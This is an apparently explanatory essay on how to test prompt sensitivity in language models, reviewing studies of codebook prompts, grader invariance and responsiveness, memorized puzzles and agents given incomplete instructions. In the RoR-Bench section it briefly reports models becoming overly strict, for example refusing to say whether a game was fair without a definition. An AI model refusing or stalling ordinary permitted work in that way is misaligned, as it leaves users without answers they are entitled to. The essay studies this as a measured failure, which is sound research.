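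Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader barely changed most results on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash's own answers, whose standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini graded them and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini did. The choice of grader can therefore create apparent sensitivity. Hua and colleagues did not report a test with reworded grading instructions, which would have answered the objection more directly.

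A grader can also hide real sensitivity. One that accepted every reply would make every model look stable. The experimenter should therefore include some replies known to be wrong, such as "\$24" for the courier problem, and confirm that the grader rejects them. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking whether a grader's scores stay stable when its prompt contains typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms.

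The grading instructions should be the same for both prompt versions, and the grader should not be told which version produced a reply. Grading some replies several times shows how much the grader's scores vary by chance. People can read the replies on which the grader and a strict program disagree, since scoring errors are most likely there. Replies with no readable answer should be counted separately from wrong ones, because an edit may have changed how the model presents its answers without affecting its ability to solve the problem.

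## Vary the information and the presentation together

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages into "urgent" and "routine", and its staff already follow a written definition of "urgent". Changing the prompt's layout often changes the model's labels. Comparing two layouts of a single prompt cannot show why, because the effect of layout may depend on whether the prompt contains the definition.

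A factorial design tests every combination of two or more factors, so an experimenter can measure how one changes the effect of another. The accuracies below are invented. The staff's labels are the answer key in all four cells, so the experimenter can score even the prompts without the definition.

| | Definition missing | Definition stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One paragraph | 60% | 90% |
| Bulleted list | 70% | 90% |

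The main effect of a factor is its average effect over the settings of the other factors. The list layout adds 10 points without the definition and nothing with it, so its main effect is 5 points, which matches neither of the two effects. The interaction is the effect with the definition minus the effect without it, or −10 points.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) calculates an interaction by adding the separate effects to a baseline and comparing the sum with the actual result. For two factors, this gives

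$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{info}} + \Delta_{\text{layout}})$$

The baseline is 60%, the definition alone adds 30 points and the list alone adds 10, so the result would be 100% if the effects simply added. It is actually 90%, so $I$ is again −10. When the formula is applied to three factors at once, as in the paper, the remainder also contains any interactions between pairs of factors, and an experimenter has to subtract those to find out whether all three interact.

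### How to read the result

| Layout effect without the definition | Layout effect with the definition | Likely source of the layout effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | None | Missing information |
| Large | Equally large | Sensitivity to context |
| None | Large | Something in the added text, such as its length |

When the layout affects the answers only if the definition is missing, it can do so because nothing else in the prompt determines the answer. Adding the definition then fixes the problem under either layout. When the layout has the same effect with or without the definition, adding the definition may raise accuracy but does not reduce the sensitivity. Many real results fall in between. If adding the definition shrinks the layout effect from 10 points to 4, both the missing information and the layout itself contribute to the sensitivity.

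Accuracy close to 0% or 100% can produce the same patterns, because it leaves little room for a layout to make a difference. The conclusion can also depend on the scale. If a layout raises accuracy from 60% to 70% without the definition and from 90% to 95% with it, adding the definition halves the layout's effect in percentage points but doubles the share of errors it removes, from a quarter to a half. An experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

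### Three codebooks taken apart

The economists Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind in *Much Ado about Prompting*, using three codebooks that researchers had written for human annotators. One covers 1,494 statements from a game in which players pay into a shared pot, and the annotator decides whether each statement is a promise or empty talk. The other two cover 493 messages from a voting game and 851 from coordination games, and the annotator judges how many steps of strategic thinking each message shows. A level-0 player ignores what others will do, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. The correct label is the one two human annotators agreed on.

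Çelebi and Penczynski divided each codebook into classification instructions, a description of the experiment, the theory behind the categories (for the strategic tasks only) and worked examples. In some prompts, they cut the instructions to one sentence. They also shortened or removed the description and the theory. Crossing these settings gave 32 prompts for each strategic task and 8 for the promise task. They tested changes in presentation with only two levels of information, a minimal prompt with one-line category descriptions and the codebook's full text without its examples. In total, they sent 703,253 requests to four models. The table shows accuracy with the minimal prompt and then with the full text.

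| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2% → 74.2% | 47.4% → 81.3% | 49.6% → 81.0% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9% → 64.3% | 52.5% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 68.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 63.3% | 53.1% → 70.8% | 38.8% → 64.4% |

With the minimal prompt, GPT 5.4 did worse on the voting game than a smaller model from the same family. A more capable model has little advantage when the prompt doesn't explain what the levels mean.

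On the promise task, the full text hardly helped. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that models already know what a promise is. But adding the codebook's 21 worked examples to the full text raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 14.0 points, to 88.2%. The model may have known the everyday concept without knowing what these annotators counted as a promise. The two annotators also had trouble with the task, and their agreement before they resolved their differences was only 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The "full" text was therefore probably still missing something needed to do the task.

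The examples also show how different parts of a prompt can supply the same information. On the voting game, GPT 5.4 scored 47.4% with the minimal prompt, 84.8% with examples added, 81.3% with the full text and 84.0% with both. Adding the separate gains to the baseline would give an impossible 118.7%, so part of the large negative interaction is a ceiling effect. The rest is consistent with overlap between the examples and definitions. Similarly, the theory helped a good deal when the instructions were one sentence long, but made little difference to the larger models once they had the full instructions. An experimenter who deletes one item from a rich prompt may therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that the item carries no useful information.

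According to the paper's summary, agreement with the human labels ranges from 82% to 88% across the four models when the prompt contains the full codebook and its examples. That range fits only GPT 5.4, as the other models' scores run from 68% to 87%.

### Layout and framing at both levels

Çelebi and Penczynski compared headings and bullet points with four plainer layouts, which gives 12 comparisons per model at each level of information. They also tested two framing elements, a sentence describing the general task and a role such as behavioural economist. They compared each element alone, and both together, with a prompt that had neither, which gives 9 comparisons. The counts below are calculated from the shares they report and include every statistically significant change in accuracy, up or down.

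| Model | Layout, minimal prompt | Layout, full text | Framing, minimal prompt | Framing, full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| All four | 25% | 4% | 50% | 11% |

Under the factorial reading, most of these effects come from missing information. The contrast is clearest for Qwen 3.5 9B, where half of the layout changes mattered with the minimal prompt and none did with the full text. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain this, since accuracy with the full text was between 63% and 83%. The effects also had no consistent direction. With the minimal prompt, all four significant framing effects raised accuracy for the small Qwen model, while four of the five lowered it for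 the large one.

A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect of practical size. Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test, which doesn't detect changes that cancel out, with a strict significance threshold of 0.001. If a new layout changed the result on 10% of the voting messages, one version would have to score almost 5 points higher than the other for the difference to be significant.

Prompt length could also explain the contrast. The full prompts are between 1,000 and 1,500 words long, while the minimal ones contain little more than the category descriptions and the required output format. Headings or a role make up a much larger part of a short prompt, and might matter more for that reason alone. A third level of information, consisting of the minimal prompt plus enough irrelevant text to match the length of the full one, would separate the two explanations. If the layout effects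 disappeared with the padded prompt too, length would be the cause, and if they remained, the cause would be the missing definitions.

### A framing sentence that carried information

Three of the four significant framing effects at full information occurred with GPT 5.4, and all three prompts included the general task sentence. That sentence alone raised accuracy by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points on the coordination games. The sentence and the role together raised accuracy by 2.8 points on promises. The role alone had no significant effect on any model that received the full text.

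The sentence names the kind of game the messages come from, which is a fact about the task, so a factor that was supposed to vary only the presentation also included task information. In the minimal prompt, this information appeared nowhere else, and Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the small Qwen model's gains to it. The case is less clear for the full text, which already described the game. There the sentence may have helped by putting the topic first, which would be an effect of presentation.

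An experimenter can avoid this problem by checking every setting of a presentation factor against the list of information a solver needs. If a framing sentence contains an item on the list, that item should appear in all the prompts. For example, the name of the game could go in the category descriptions, and the framing sentence could then vary without adding or removing a fact.

### Irrelevant text and extra reasoning

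Çelebi and Penczynski also lengthened the codebook by between 50% and 275%. One version added relevant explanation, and a control added the same amount of irrelevant text. Neither had a significant effect on GPT 5.4. The comparison is useful because a gain from the explanation alone would have shown that the codebook was incomplete, while a loss in both versions would have suggested that the added length was the problem. Both additions affected smaller models, but mostly not when the prompt included worked examples.

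Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than 1 point for all four models when the prompt included no examples. GPT 5.4 did about as well with the original codebook, which included notes on payment and software, as with the cleaned version. The companion website to *Much Ado about Prompting* shows the original, the explanations and the irrelevant text side by side, so readers can judge whether an addition was really irrelevant.

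Letting a model reason before it answers might make up for missing information. The table shows how much high reasoning effort changed GPT 5.4's accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt had no examples.

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | +9.5 | −11.5 | +19.7 |
| Full text | −1.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 |

None of the changes with the full text was significant. With the minimal prompt, reasoning closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to the full text on the coordination games but worsened results on the voting game. A model can only guess a researcher's definition, however much it reasons, and perhaps it guessed well for one codebook and badly for the other. Smaller models gained 6.5 to 9.4 points from reasoning with the full text on promises, so some of their errors had a cause other than missing information.

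These codebooks are a favourable case because their categories come from formal theories and players of a fixed game write about a narrow range of topics. Çelebi and Penczynski warn that models may be less steady on tweets or interviews, and that many codebooks in the social sciences are closer to their minimal prompt. They also scored only the messages on which both annotators agreed. That removed the borderline cases, where presentation might matter most.

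### Ten minimal prompts and ten fuller ones

Pecher and colleagues compare minimal and fuller ("instruction") prompts at the lower end of the range of detail, using older and smaller models. The table shows average accuracy for models without instruction training over ten prompts of each kind, with the standard deviation between prompts in brackets. A model's answer is the label to which it gave the highest probability.

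| Task and model | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Film reviews, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

The variation between prompts on MMLU almost disappears, which suggests that information was missing, but most of that variation came from a few prompts. Pecher and colleagues report separate averages for prompts that gave the option letters above-average and below-average probability. These figures imply that seven minimal prompts averaged 52.7% and three averaged 22.4%, about the level of guessing. An option letter had an average probability of 0.02% under the three weak prompts, compared with 3.1% under the others, so the model was probably about to write something other than a letter. A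 reader who saw only the standard deviation would expect a more general weakness than a specific gap in three prompts.

On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, the instruction prompts lowered accuracy for all three models that had no instruction training. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset or the models. The instruction prompts also listed the labels without defining them, so a solver might still have lacked information it needed to classify the articles.

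Scores near zero can make a model look insensitive to prompt changes. When LLaMA-3.1-8B had to write the label for a film review, the standard deviation between prompts rose from 3.6 points with minimal prompts to 21.3 with instruction prompts. The minimal prompts almost never produced a correct label, so their scores had little room to vary, and the increase may not mean that more information made the model more sensitive.

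No minimal prompt has a counterpart with the same wording plus instructions, so the comparison is not a full factorial design. GPT-4o also wrote some of the prompts, mostly instruction prompts, after seeing existing ones. If its versions resembled each other closely, the instruction set would show less variation regardless of the information it contained. A cleaner comparison adds two worked examples per category to the same minimal prompts. For the instruction-trained version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the examples reduced the standard deviation on MMLU from 20.7 points to 2.4 and raised accuracy from 51.2% to 66.7%.

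### What linear probes add

A model may give a wrong label because it interprets the text incorrectly or because it doesn't identify the task as labeling. Pecher and colleagues looked inside the models to distinguish these causes. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the correct label from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, that layer contains information about the label that a weighted sum of its activations can extract.

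For most models and tasks, probes on the middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt. Accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell to near chance in the last layers. LLaMA-2's accuracy fell earlier, however, and was near chance on MMLU. For LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU, probes were clearly more accurate with instruction prompts than with minimal ones. Pecher and colleagues conclude that a minimal prompt barely harms the model's internal processing and mainly affects the last layers, where the model forms its output.

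A probe learns the task from labelled examples, so its success shows only that the activations distinguish good reviews from bad ones, not that the model represented the request to classify them. To test whether it did, an experimenter could pair the same reviews with several different tasks and train a probe to identify the task from the activations.

The failure in the last layers is also puzzling. A model calculates its word probabilities from the last layer using essentially a weighted sum, and with instruction prompts LLaMA-3.1-8B ranked the correct sentiment first 85.4% of the time. Some linear classifier on the last layer must therefore be at least that accurate. Unless the probes used activations from a different part of the prompt, their training seems to have failed to find it.

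Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe the activations differently. They gave models of up to 4 billion parameters the same questions in 12 templates and measured how far apart the templates' activations were. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They connect it to the output through an approximate upper limit,

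$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

Here $\Delta \log \pi$ is the change in the log probability of the correct answer, the gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ measures how strongly that log probability responds to small changes in the activations $h$, and $\Delta h$ is the difference between the two prompts' activations. A large distance between the activations allows a large change in the output but doesn't guarantee one. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, which would increase the distance even if the angle between them stayed the same. The same probe can still work on two prompts whose activations are far apart, so Liu and Chu's results are compatible with those of Pecher and colleagues.

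### Competing tasks inside a model

In a third study, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the task itself in the output of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They translated each head's output into the words it most resembled. For "The capital city of Japan is", some heads produced words such as "cities", which describe the task rather than the answer. On average, 73% of these task heads were the same whether the prompt described a task or illustrated it with examples.

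Prompts that led to correct answers activated these heads more strongly than prompts that failed. To test whether the stronger activation caused the correct answers, Yang, Li and colleagues replaced the heads' activity in failed prompts with scaled-up average activity from successful ones. This repaired some of the failures, but the heads explain only part of the models' behaviour. Activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

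In some failed prompts, a second task seemed to compete with the intended one. One prompt pairs "Siri" with "Apple" and "Hwasong-6", a missile, with "North Korea", then asks for the partner of "Bluesmobile", a car from a film. The intended answer is its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Prompts with an ambiguous pair like "Hwasong-6" and "North Korea" activated the heads for "maker" less strongly, and those for "country" more strongly, than prompts with clear pairs such as "Gmail" and "Google".

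If a prompt supports two tasks almost equally, a small change in wording may be enough to change which one the model performs, while a clear definition would keep one task much better supported than the other. This could explain why presentation matters more when information is missing, but Yang, Li and colleagues did not vary layout and information together, so the explanation remains a guess.

Their example is also harder to classify than it looks. They call the missile pair ambiguous, which is true of the pair on its own because North Korea is both a country and the missile's maker. But Apple is not a country, so only the "maker" reading fits both pairs. A careful solver therefore has enough information, which makes the misleading pair a distraction and the model's error a case of context sensitivity.

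### Does stability show that a prompt is complete?

Çelebi and Penczynski propose using their findings to test whether a prompt is complete. If well-specified prompts produce consistent labels under any layout or wording, and underspecified ones do not, a researcher could reword a prompt and check whether the labels change. This test would be easy to run because it needs no answer key.

In their results for GPT 5.4-nano, only one of the 12 layout changes had a significant effect with the minimal prompt, the same number as with the full text. Yet the model's accuracy on the two strategic tasks was 16 to 18 points lower with the minimal prompt. A researcher who relied on layout changes would have missed this loss and accepted the prompt. Framing changes would have given a better warning, since five of the nine had significant effects, but part of that signal came from a sentence that added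 information.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* gives stronger evidence against the proposal. It tested three models on ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 short programming tasks from the MBPP collection. Each model wrote ten programs for each version at a temperature of 0.8, and the experimenters ran the programs on the same test inputs. All ten programs behaved identically in 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

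Many of these consistent programs were wrong. All ten attempts produced the same incorrect behaviour in 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, compared with 10% to 11% of the originals. One original task already had a gap of this kind. The task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, but the description doesn't specify which of them count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the answer key required the largest whole number.

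Ten attempts can produce identical results even when a task has a second interpretation. If that interpretation had a 26% chance of appearing in each attempt, ten attempts would still miss it about 5% of the time. With 25 attempts, the share of tasks with identical programs fell to between 23.8% and 61.6%, which still leaves many silent failures.

This evidence bears on the proposal only indirectly, because the models received the same description every time and a reworded one might have led them to a different reading. But models often fill a gap with a default assumption, as Yang and colleagues found with unstated requirements, and a strong default could persist through rewording as easily as through repetition. Testing this would require rewording the flawed descriptions without repairing them and counting how many still produce a single behaviour.

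Stable answers are some evidence that a prompt is complete. On average, inconsistency between programs was 2.79 times as high for the flawed descriptions as for the originals. Suppose 90% of complete prompts and 60% of incomplete ones give stable answers. A stable result would then multiply the odds that a prompt is complete by only 1.5, while an unstable result would multiply the odds that it is incomplete by 4. Neither result is conclusive, because models also change their answers to fully specified questions, and a model that never changes its answer would give stable results even for incomplete prompts. Rewording therefore cannot replace checking the prompt against the list of what a solver needs.

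## Test whether the model responds when necessary information changes

A program that replies "\$34" to every prompt passes every test that changes only the context, so invariance means little without a test of whether the answer changes when necessary information does. Chen and colleagues applied CheckList's pair of tests to graders (language models that judge a text against a criterion) and defined a metric for each test.

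### Two measures, S and R

S measures invariance. It is the share of context edits after which a grader keeps its verdict. R measures responsiveness, the share of necessary edits after which the verdict changes. If $J(x)$ is the grader's verdict on a text $x$, and $T(x)$ is the edited text, then

$$S = \Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)] \text{ for context edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(T(x)) \neq J(x)] \text{ for necessary edits}$$

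Suppose a grader keeps its verdict after 95 of 100 edits to contextual features and changes it after 30 of 100 edits to necessary information. Its S is 0.95 and its R is 0.30.

| | High R | Low R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **High S** | Responds only to what matters | Reliable, but misses changes that matter |
| **Low S** | May change its verdict after any edit | Responds to the wrong things |

An experimenter who measures only S cannot distinguish the two graders in the top row.

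Suppose a grader keeps its verdict with probability $s$ after a context edit and changes it with probability $r$ after a necessary edit. Chen and colleagues prove that $s$ and $r$ can each take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the value of the other, because they describe responses to different edited texts. Researchers therefore can't infer responsiveness from any amount of evidence of stability.

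Either number is also easy to maximize alone. A grader that always gives the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Chen and colleagues therefore always report S alongside R, and they treat R as uninterpretable when S falls below a preset minimum.

They also argue that no single score can replace the pair, because an ordinary average gives both of these useless graders 0.5. That argument is weaker against the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of two numbers and gives both graders zero. But the harmonic mean still doesn't show how a grader fails. A grader with an S of 0.95 and an R of 0.32 has the same harmonic mean as one with the numbers reversed, although the first misses important changes and the second reacts to trivial ones.

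R counts changes of verdict, whether or not the verdicts are correct. A grader that wrongly rejects a sound claim and then wrongly accepts an exaggerated version of it counts as responsive. Experimenters should therefore also report accuracy on both versions.

### Seven graders at similar levels of invariance

Chen and colleagues asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The necessary edits exaggerated a well-supported claim while changing as few words as possible. For example, "in this basin" might become "in all basins". The context edits changed a sentence's formatting, formality or clause order.

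One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then judged which version, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which was the original. An edit entered the test only if most of their judgments matched its intended effect. 246 of 288 edits to necessary information passed, but only 96 of 190 edits to context did.

Almost all the lost context edits were of two types that made sentences longer. At first, the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that was not in the evidence. A filter removed these phrases, but the annotators still disagreed about whether extra description changes a claim, so Chen and colleagues excluded both types. The reported S therefore covers only formatting, formality and order, and might be lower with a wider range of edits.

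To compare graders fairly, an experimenter also has to hold S roughly constant. A grader that changes its verdict easily will respond to more necessary edits and more context edits, so a high R may reflect only that tendency. Chen and colleagues asked each grader for a numerical score and converted the scores into verdicts with their own cut-off, which they could move to raise one measure while lowering the other. They then compared the graders at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

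| Grader | S | R, all necessary edits | R, scope | R, strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
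| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the graders changed their verdicts after 5.5% of context edits and 31.9% of necessary edits. They distinguished between the two to some extent, but missed about two-thirds of the necessary edits. A test of invariance alone would have made all seven graders look good.

The matching is imperfect because S still ranges from 0.906 to 0.979. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, and its R might have been higher at a cut-off with an S near 0.91. The order of the graders is therefore less certain than the overall gap between S and R.

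Random variation probably explains little of that gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same text the same score only 41% of the time, even at temperature zero. But it changed its verdict after 8.3% of context edits, so noise can account for only a small part of its R of 0.561. It is less clear how far the result extends, because most of the seven models are small or inexpensive and larger ones may respond more often. Chen and colleagues also describe the study as covering four domains but report only combined results.

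### Changes of scope and changes of strength

The necessary edits fall into two groups. A scope edit extends a claim to more situations, such as by changing "some patients" to "all patients". A strength edit keeps the situations the same but makes the claim more definite, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially".

All seven graders responded to scope edits more often than strength edits, though the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout. The average gap was 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. The graders responded to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier such as "some", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

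Deleted words may be harder to notice because they are no longer in the text, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the graders responded to only 23.5% of edits that added a word such as "substantially". The rates for strength and scope edits also overlap. The graders noticed the removal of a stated condition, a strength edit, 37.9% of the time, more often than they noticed two of the four types of scope edit.

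An average R therefore depends on which necessary edits the experimenter chose, so experimenters should report R separately for each type. Chen and colleagues also claim in their abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but their results section lists this effect as not measured, so it is still a prediction.

### Familiar problems with one altered condition

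Open questions allow more kinds of error than a grader's verdict. If the courier problem now says two parcels travel free, a model might correctly reply \$26, repeat the old answer of \$34, or charge for only those two parcels and reply \$18. The \$26 and \$18 answers would count the same in R because both differ from the old answer. An experimenter should count correct answers, old answers and new errors separately.

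A model is particularly at risk of repeating an old answer when a problem is well known, because it may have seen the original many times in training. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language collection of simple puzzles. People collected familiar puzzles that leading models could solve, then changed a few words so that the original method no longer worked. In one puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must work out when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet.

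On 158 pairs of text problems, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5% on the originals to 22.7% on the altered versions. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%, and scores across all the models fell by an average of 52.0 points. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better on the originals but not on the altered versions.

A model might reasonably suspect a typing error when a question asks how long two cars driving apart will take to meet. To test this explanation, Yan and colleagues added a sentence in which they guaranteed that the problem was correct and asked the model to follow its literal meaning. Scores on the altered problems rose by only about 5 points on average, although o1's rose by 11. The added sentence also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict, for example refusing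 to say whether a game was fair without a definition of "fair".

The altered puzzles may also have been harder. Of the 158, 32 had no solution, and models may tend not to give that answer. But a model that failed all 32 could still have scored about 80%, so these puzzles alone cannot explain scores below 30%. The annotators chose original puzzles that models already solved, which probably exaggerates the drop somewhat.

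In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a design that separates some of these explanations. They took 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark and edited each in two ways. Both edits changed the correct answer while altering as little of the text as possible. The original method still worked after the simple edit, but the hard edit required a different and more difficult method.

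| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The strongest models handled the simple edits almost as well as the originals, so they were responding to the new information. They scored lower after the hard edits partly because they relied on remembered methods and partly because the new problems were harder.

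In one problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them give a presentation. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. The edited problem gives the presenters an order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter is in the middle in a third of the arrangements where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 repeated attempts, it was right half the time, and only 30% of its errors were of this kind. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the model understood the problem or that it was repeating a remembered solution.

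Models seldom gave the original answer to a problem changed by a hard edit. Such answers made up less than 10% of errors for 15 of the 18 models. A model relying on memory can also give a new wrong answer by applying the old method to the new numbers. Huang, Guo and colleagues looked for this in 20 wrong solutions, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memory. These estimates are rough, because even with 20 errors for each model, o1-mini's true share could be from about 22% to 61%.

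The simple edits give clearer evidence of memorization because they don't require a new method. The 279 problems came from both the public training portion of MATH and its test portion. After the simple edit, the accuracy of MetaMath-13B, a small mathematical model, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly on the test problems, from 5.2% to 7.8%. A general increase in difficulty would have lowered accuracy on both groups, so the model had probably memorized some of the training problems. The much stronger o1-mini did not show this pattern.

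A familiar solution can mislead a model even when it appears in the prompt. When Huang, Guo and colleagues showed models the original problem with its solution, the large commercial models solved some of the hard edits they had failed before, but failed many they had solved. For most models, the net gain was less than 5 points. An experimenter could estimate the effect of memory directly by comparing a model's performance on an edited famous problem with its performance on a new one of the same difficulty that has no published original.

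None of these models is newer than early 2025, and current ones may do much better.

### Removal edits need a different score

After a removal edit, no single answer is correct, so S and R do not apply. If the amount of the courier's fee is missing, a good reply asks for it or says that the total cannot be determined without it. Replying "\$34, assuming the fee is \$10" is less useful, but the reader can at least see that the fee is an assumption. A plain "\$34" is the worst reply because the reader cannot tell that the fee was guessed.

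Models can be poor at recognizing such cases. Yan and colleagues report that many leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognized fewer than 10% of the unsolvable puzzles. But a model that always asked for more information would pass every test that removes necessary information. The experimenter should therefore also count how often the model asks unnecessary questions about complete prompts. This count would have shown that Gemini 2.0 Pro was too strict.

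### Agents with incomplete instructions

Missing information can do more harm when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as a file editor. Agents run inside a harness, the software that passes information to the model and executes its actions. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Three attempts at each combination gave 20,160 runs.

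A run counted as complete if it produced the required result by the required steps, compliant if it broke none of the original task's constraints, and successful if it was both.

| Instructions | Complete | Compliant | Successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
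| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 points and unclear constraints lowered compliance by 73.0 points. These figures show how much the information mattered, but they are poor measures of the agents' judgment because Huang, Li and colleagues scored every version against the original task, including requirements that the agent could not see. An agent could therefore be marked down for opening a file it didn't know was off limits.

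The agents can reasonably take more blame for failing to ask. In the experiment, nobody answered their questions, so a run that rightly stopped to ask counted as incomplete. Huang, Li and colleagues therefore estimated what answers might have achieved. Let $J$ be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 if the agent asked a question, and let $F$ be the average success of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. The estimated success is

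$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF$$

If asking any question brought out all the missing information, average success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

The small second gain suggests that agents rarely asked about constraints. If the agents that asked would have succeeded about 76.5% of the time with full instructions, a gain of 3.2 points means that they asked in only about 4% of runs. For missing goals, the gain of 24.1 points means that they asked in at least 24%. A missing goal is hard to overlook because the agent doesn't know what to produce, but instructions that lack a constraint can look complete, just as the courier problem remains solvable when the whole fee is deleted. To test whether an agent notices a gap, an experimenter should leave some sign of it, such as a reference to "the access rules" without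 the rules.

The harness also affected how often agents asked. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A test in a single harness cannot show whether a tendency to ask comes from the model or the harness.

### Research agents that answer a broader question

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search for sources and write long reports with citations. The team examined 176 cases in which researchers had added information after an unsatisfactory first answer, to see what people leave out of their questions. The first question lacked limits on its scope in 45% of cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The team then removed such details from the questions in three benchmarks and scored the reports against the requirements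 of the original questions.

The table shows what happened on one of the benchmarks, ResearchQA, when they removed all three kinds of detail.

| Agent | Score, full question | Score, shortened question | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR Tulu-8B | 79.1% | 29.4% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0% | 21.5% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
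| Tongyi-DR | 84.0% | 33.4% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

GPT-5.4 replied with a question most often, which may have lowered its score because a question contains none of the required content. Even if every such reply scored zero, its other replies would have averaged only about 26%. Removing only the scope or the terminology also lowered scores substantially in most cases, while removing preferences usually had less effect.

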